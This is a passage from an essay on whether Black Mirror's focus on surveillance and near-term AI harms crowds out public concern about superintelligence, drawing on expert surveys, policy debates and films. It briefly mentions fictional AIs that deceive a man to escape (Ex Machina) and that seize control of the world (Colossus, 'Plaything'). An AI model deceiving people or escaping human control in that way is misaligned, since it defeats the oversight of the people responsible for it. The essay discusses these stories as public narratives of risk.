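These writers discuss politics and activism, and none of them mentions *Black Mirror*. Extending their argument to the series is only an inference, though a reasonable one, since Brooker says the villain is never technology. The usual survey questions wouldn't detect the problem, because someone can be very worried about superintelligence while imagining a dictator in charge of it. A better question would be whether a highly capable AI could do great harm even if its makers meant well and nobody misused it. If regular viewers of *Black Mirror* answered "no" more often than similar people who don't watch it, that would support the argument.

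### Which danger deserves the attention?

For people who think near-term harms matter more, the series' choice of subjects is a strength. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. The article also questions whether existential risk should come first, because people in poorer countries are already suffering from AI-driven misinformation.

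Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* applied this argument to fiction. They complained that popular culture polarises views of AI, and that stories about superintelligence, while important, may distract from pressing issues. One pointed out that vivid scenarios in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The experts were speaking about stories in general, but if they are right, *Black Mirror*, as a series about surveillance and subscriptions, helps to correct an imbalance that other fiction created.

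In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price replies to the Nature editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both present harms and existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the distraction argument more systematically. Critics say, for example, that talk of existential risk creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may have attracted the investment first, and that the investment then made people worry about existential risk. It also questions whether more investment would distract anyone from present harms. Similarly, anyone who blames *Black Mirror* for public indifference to superintelligence has to show that the public is indifferent, that the series caused this, and that it did so through fear of near-term harms.

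Specialists don't agree on which AI risk is most concerning. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most over the five years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 per cent of the experts picked. Concentration of power was picked by 23.5 per cent, disinformation by 22.1 per cent, and dangerous capabilities by 21.6 per cent. If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk, so even the most common choice drew only about twice that share. Some experts may also have left out dangers they expect after 2030.

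The two kinds of danger may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make existential catastrophes more likely. For example, deepfakes could destroy trust between governments when they need to agree on limits for a dangerous system. On this view, a viewer whom *Black Mirror* has made more alert to fake videos is also helping to reduce the larger danger, even if she has never heard of that danger.

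Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce existential risk, but they think that talk of extinction frightens people into changing the subject. As a tactic, they recommend campaigning about harms to jobs and children instead. Public pressure over those harms could lead to rules that also make the most powerful systems safer. They mention *Black Mirror* once, as a sign that popular media influence how the public discusses technology. They say that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have helped people imagine losing control of AI, but have also made the idea seem to belong with "superhero villains".

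If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, the series may prepare people for the danger of superintelligence better than a film about a robot war does. "Common People" shows a couple who depend completely on Rivermind, a system they can't control, and viewers can easily imagine themselves in that position. But viewers have to make the connection between Rivermind and superintelligence themselves, whereas a campaign can tell people which law to support.

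### Can lawmakers deal with both?

Concern about one kind of AI risk could displace concern about another in parliaments, even if this never happens in individuals' thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility in response to Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which tested individuals and therefore did not examine effects on funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

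Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, once believed that existential-risk warnings distracted from present harms. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says he was wrong about both individual opinion and the groups that lobby for new policies. He says that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, safety campaigners and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts, although they seldom work together. The EU's AI Act also addresses both concerns. It bans social scoring and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce wider risks, which can include losing control of the models.

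Mowshowitz thinks arguments about AI ethics have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that officials are reluctant to listen to warnings about existential risk. If he is right, the ethics arguments have hurt those warnings because officials associate the two, not because they lacked the time for both.

Studies of crowding out should measure the amount of attention each fear receives as well as its share. Suppose a parliament holds four hearings on AI in one year, one of them about losing control of it, and five years later holds twenty, three of them about losing control. The number of hearings on losing control has tripled, although their share has fallen from 25 to 15 per cent, which on its own would suggest displacement. Interest in near-term harms may have led to most of the new hearings, including some of the additional ones about losing control.

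### What would viewers have thought about instead?

*Black Mirror* could have drawn viewers' attention away from superintelligence only if they would otherwise have thought about it. Most people who skip an episode presumably watch something else, and most television has nothing to do with AI. Someone who watched the murder drama *Adolescence* instead would not have thought about superintelligence or killer robots.

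A viewer looking for a story about AI would have had a better chance of finding a dangerous machine. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) lists films that have shaped public ideas of AI, including *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), *The Terminator* (1984) and *Ex Machina* (2014). In *Colossus*, an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes control of the world. That plot is closer to a misaligned superintelligence than almost anything in *Black Mirror*. In *Ex Machina*, an AI deceives a man to escape. But these films were available anyway, and watching *Black Mirror* probably makes people more likely to seek them out. If the series did replace one robot in viewers' minds, it was most likely the armed metal skeleton from *The Terminator*.

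Without *Black Mirror*, people would have used other names for the same fears. *“Black Mirror?”* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,053 social media comments in English and Chinese about the Looki L1, a wearable camera that uses AI to turn its owner's day into a searchable record. Some people called it "Straight out of Black Mirror", while others mentioned *1984* or Big Brother. One wrote that "1984 wasn't supposed to be a product roadmap". A camera that records everyone nearby makes people think of surveillance, whichever story they compare it to. Without the series, these commenters would probably have mentioned Orwell more often, and there is no reason to think they would have brought up superintelligence.

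People may be more likely to start thinking about superintelligence when someone they take seriously warns them about it. Neri and Cozman (2020), cited in *My Boss the Computer*, found that warnings from figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk could change how people judge the risks of AI. But according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), few studies have looked at how people change their minds after hearing the arguments for existential risk.

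A stronger criticism is that the series missed an opportunity. It had a worldwide audience from 2016 but did not show an AI with its own goals taking control until "Plaything" in 2025. If Brooker had written such stories from the beginning, more people might fear a superintelligence today. Someone who thinks the danger is real could fairly regret their absence, but failing to create that fear is not the same as drawing it away from viewers who already had it.
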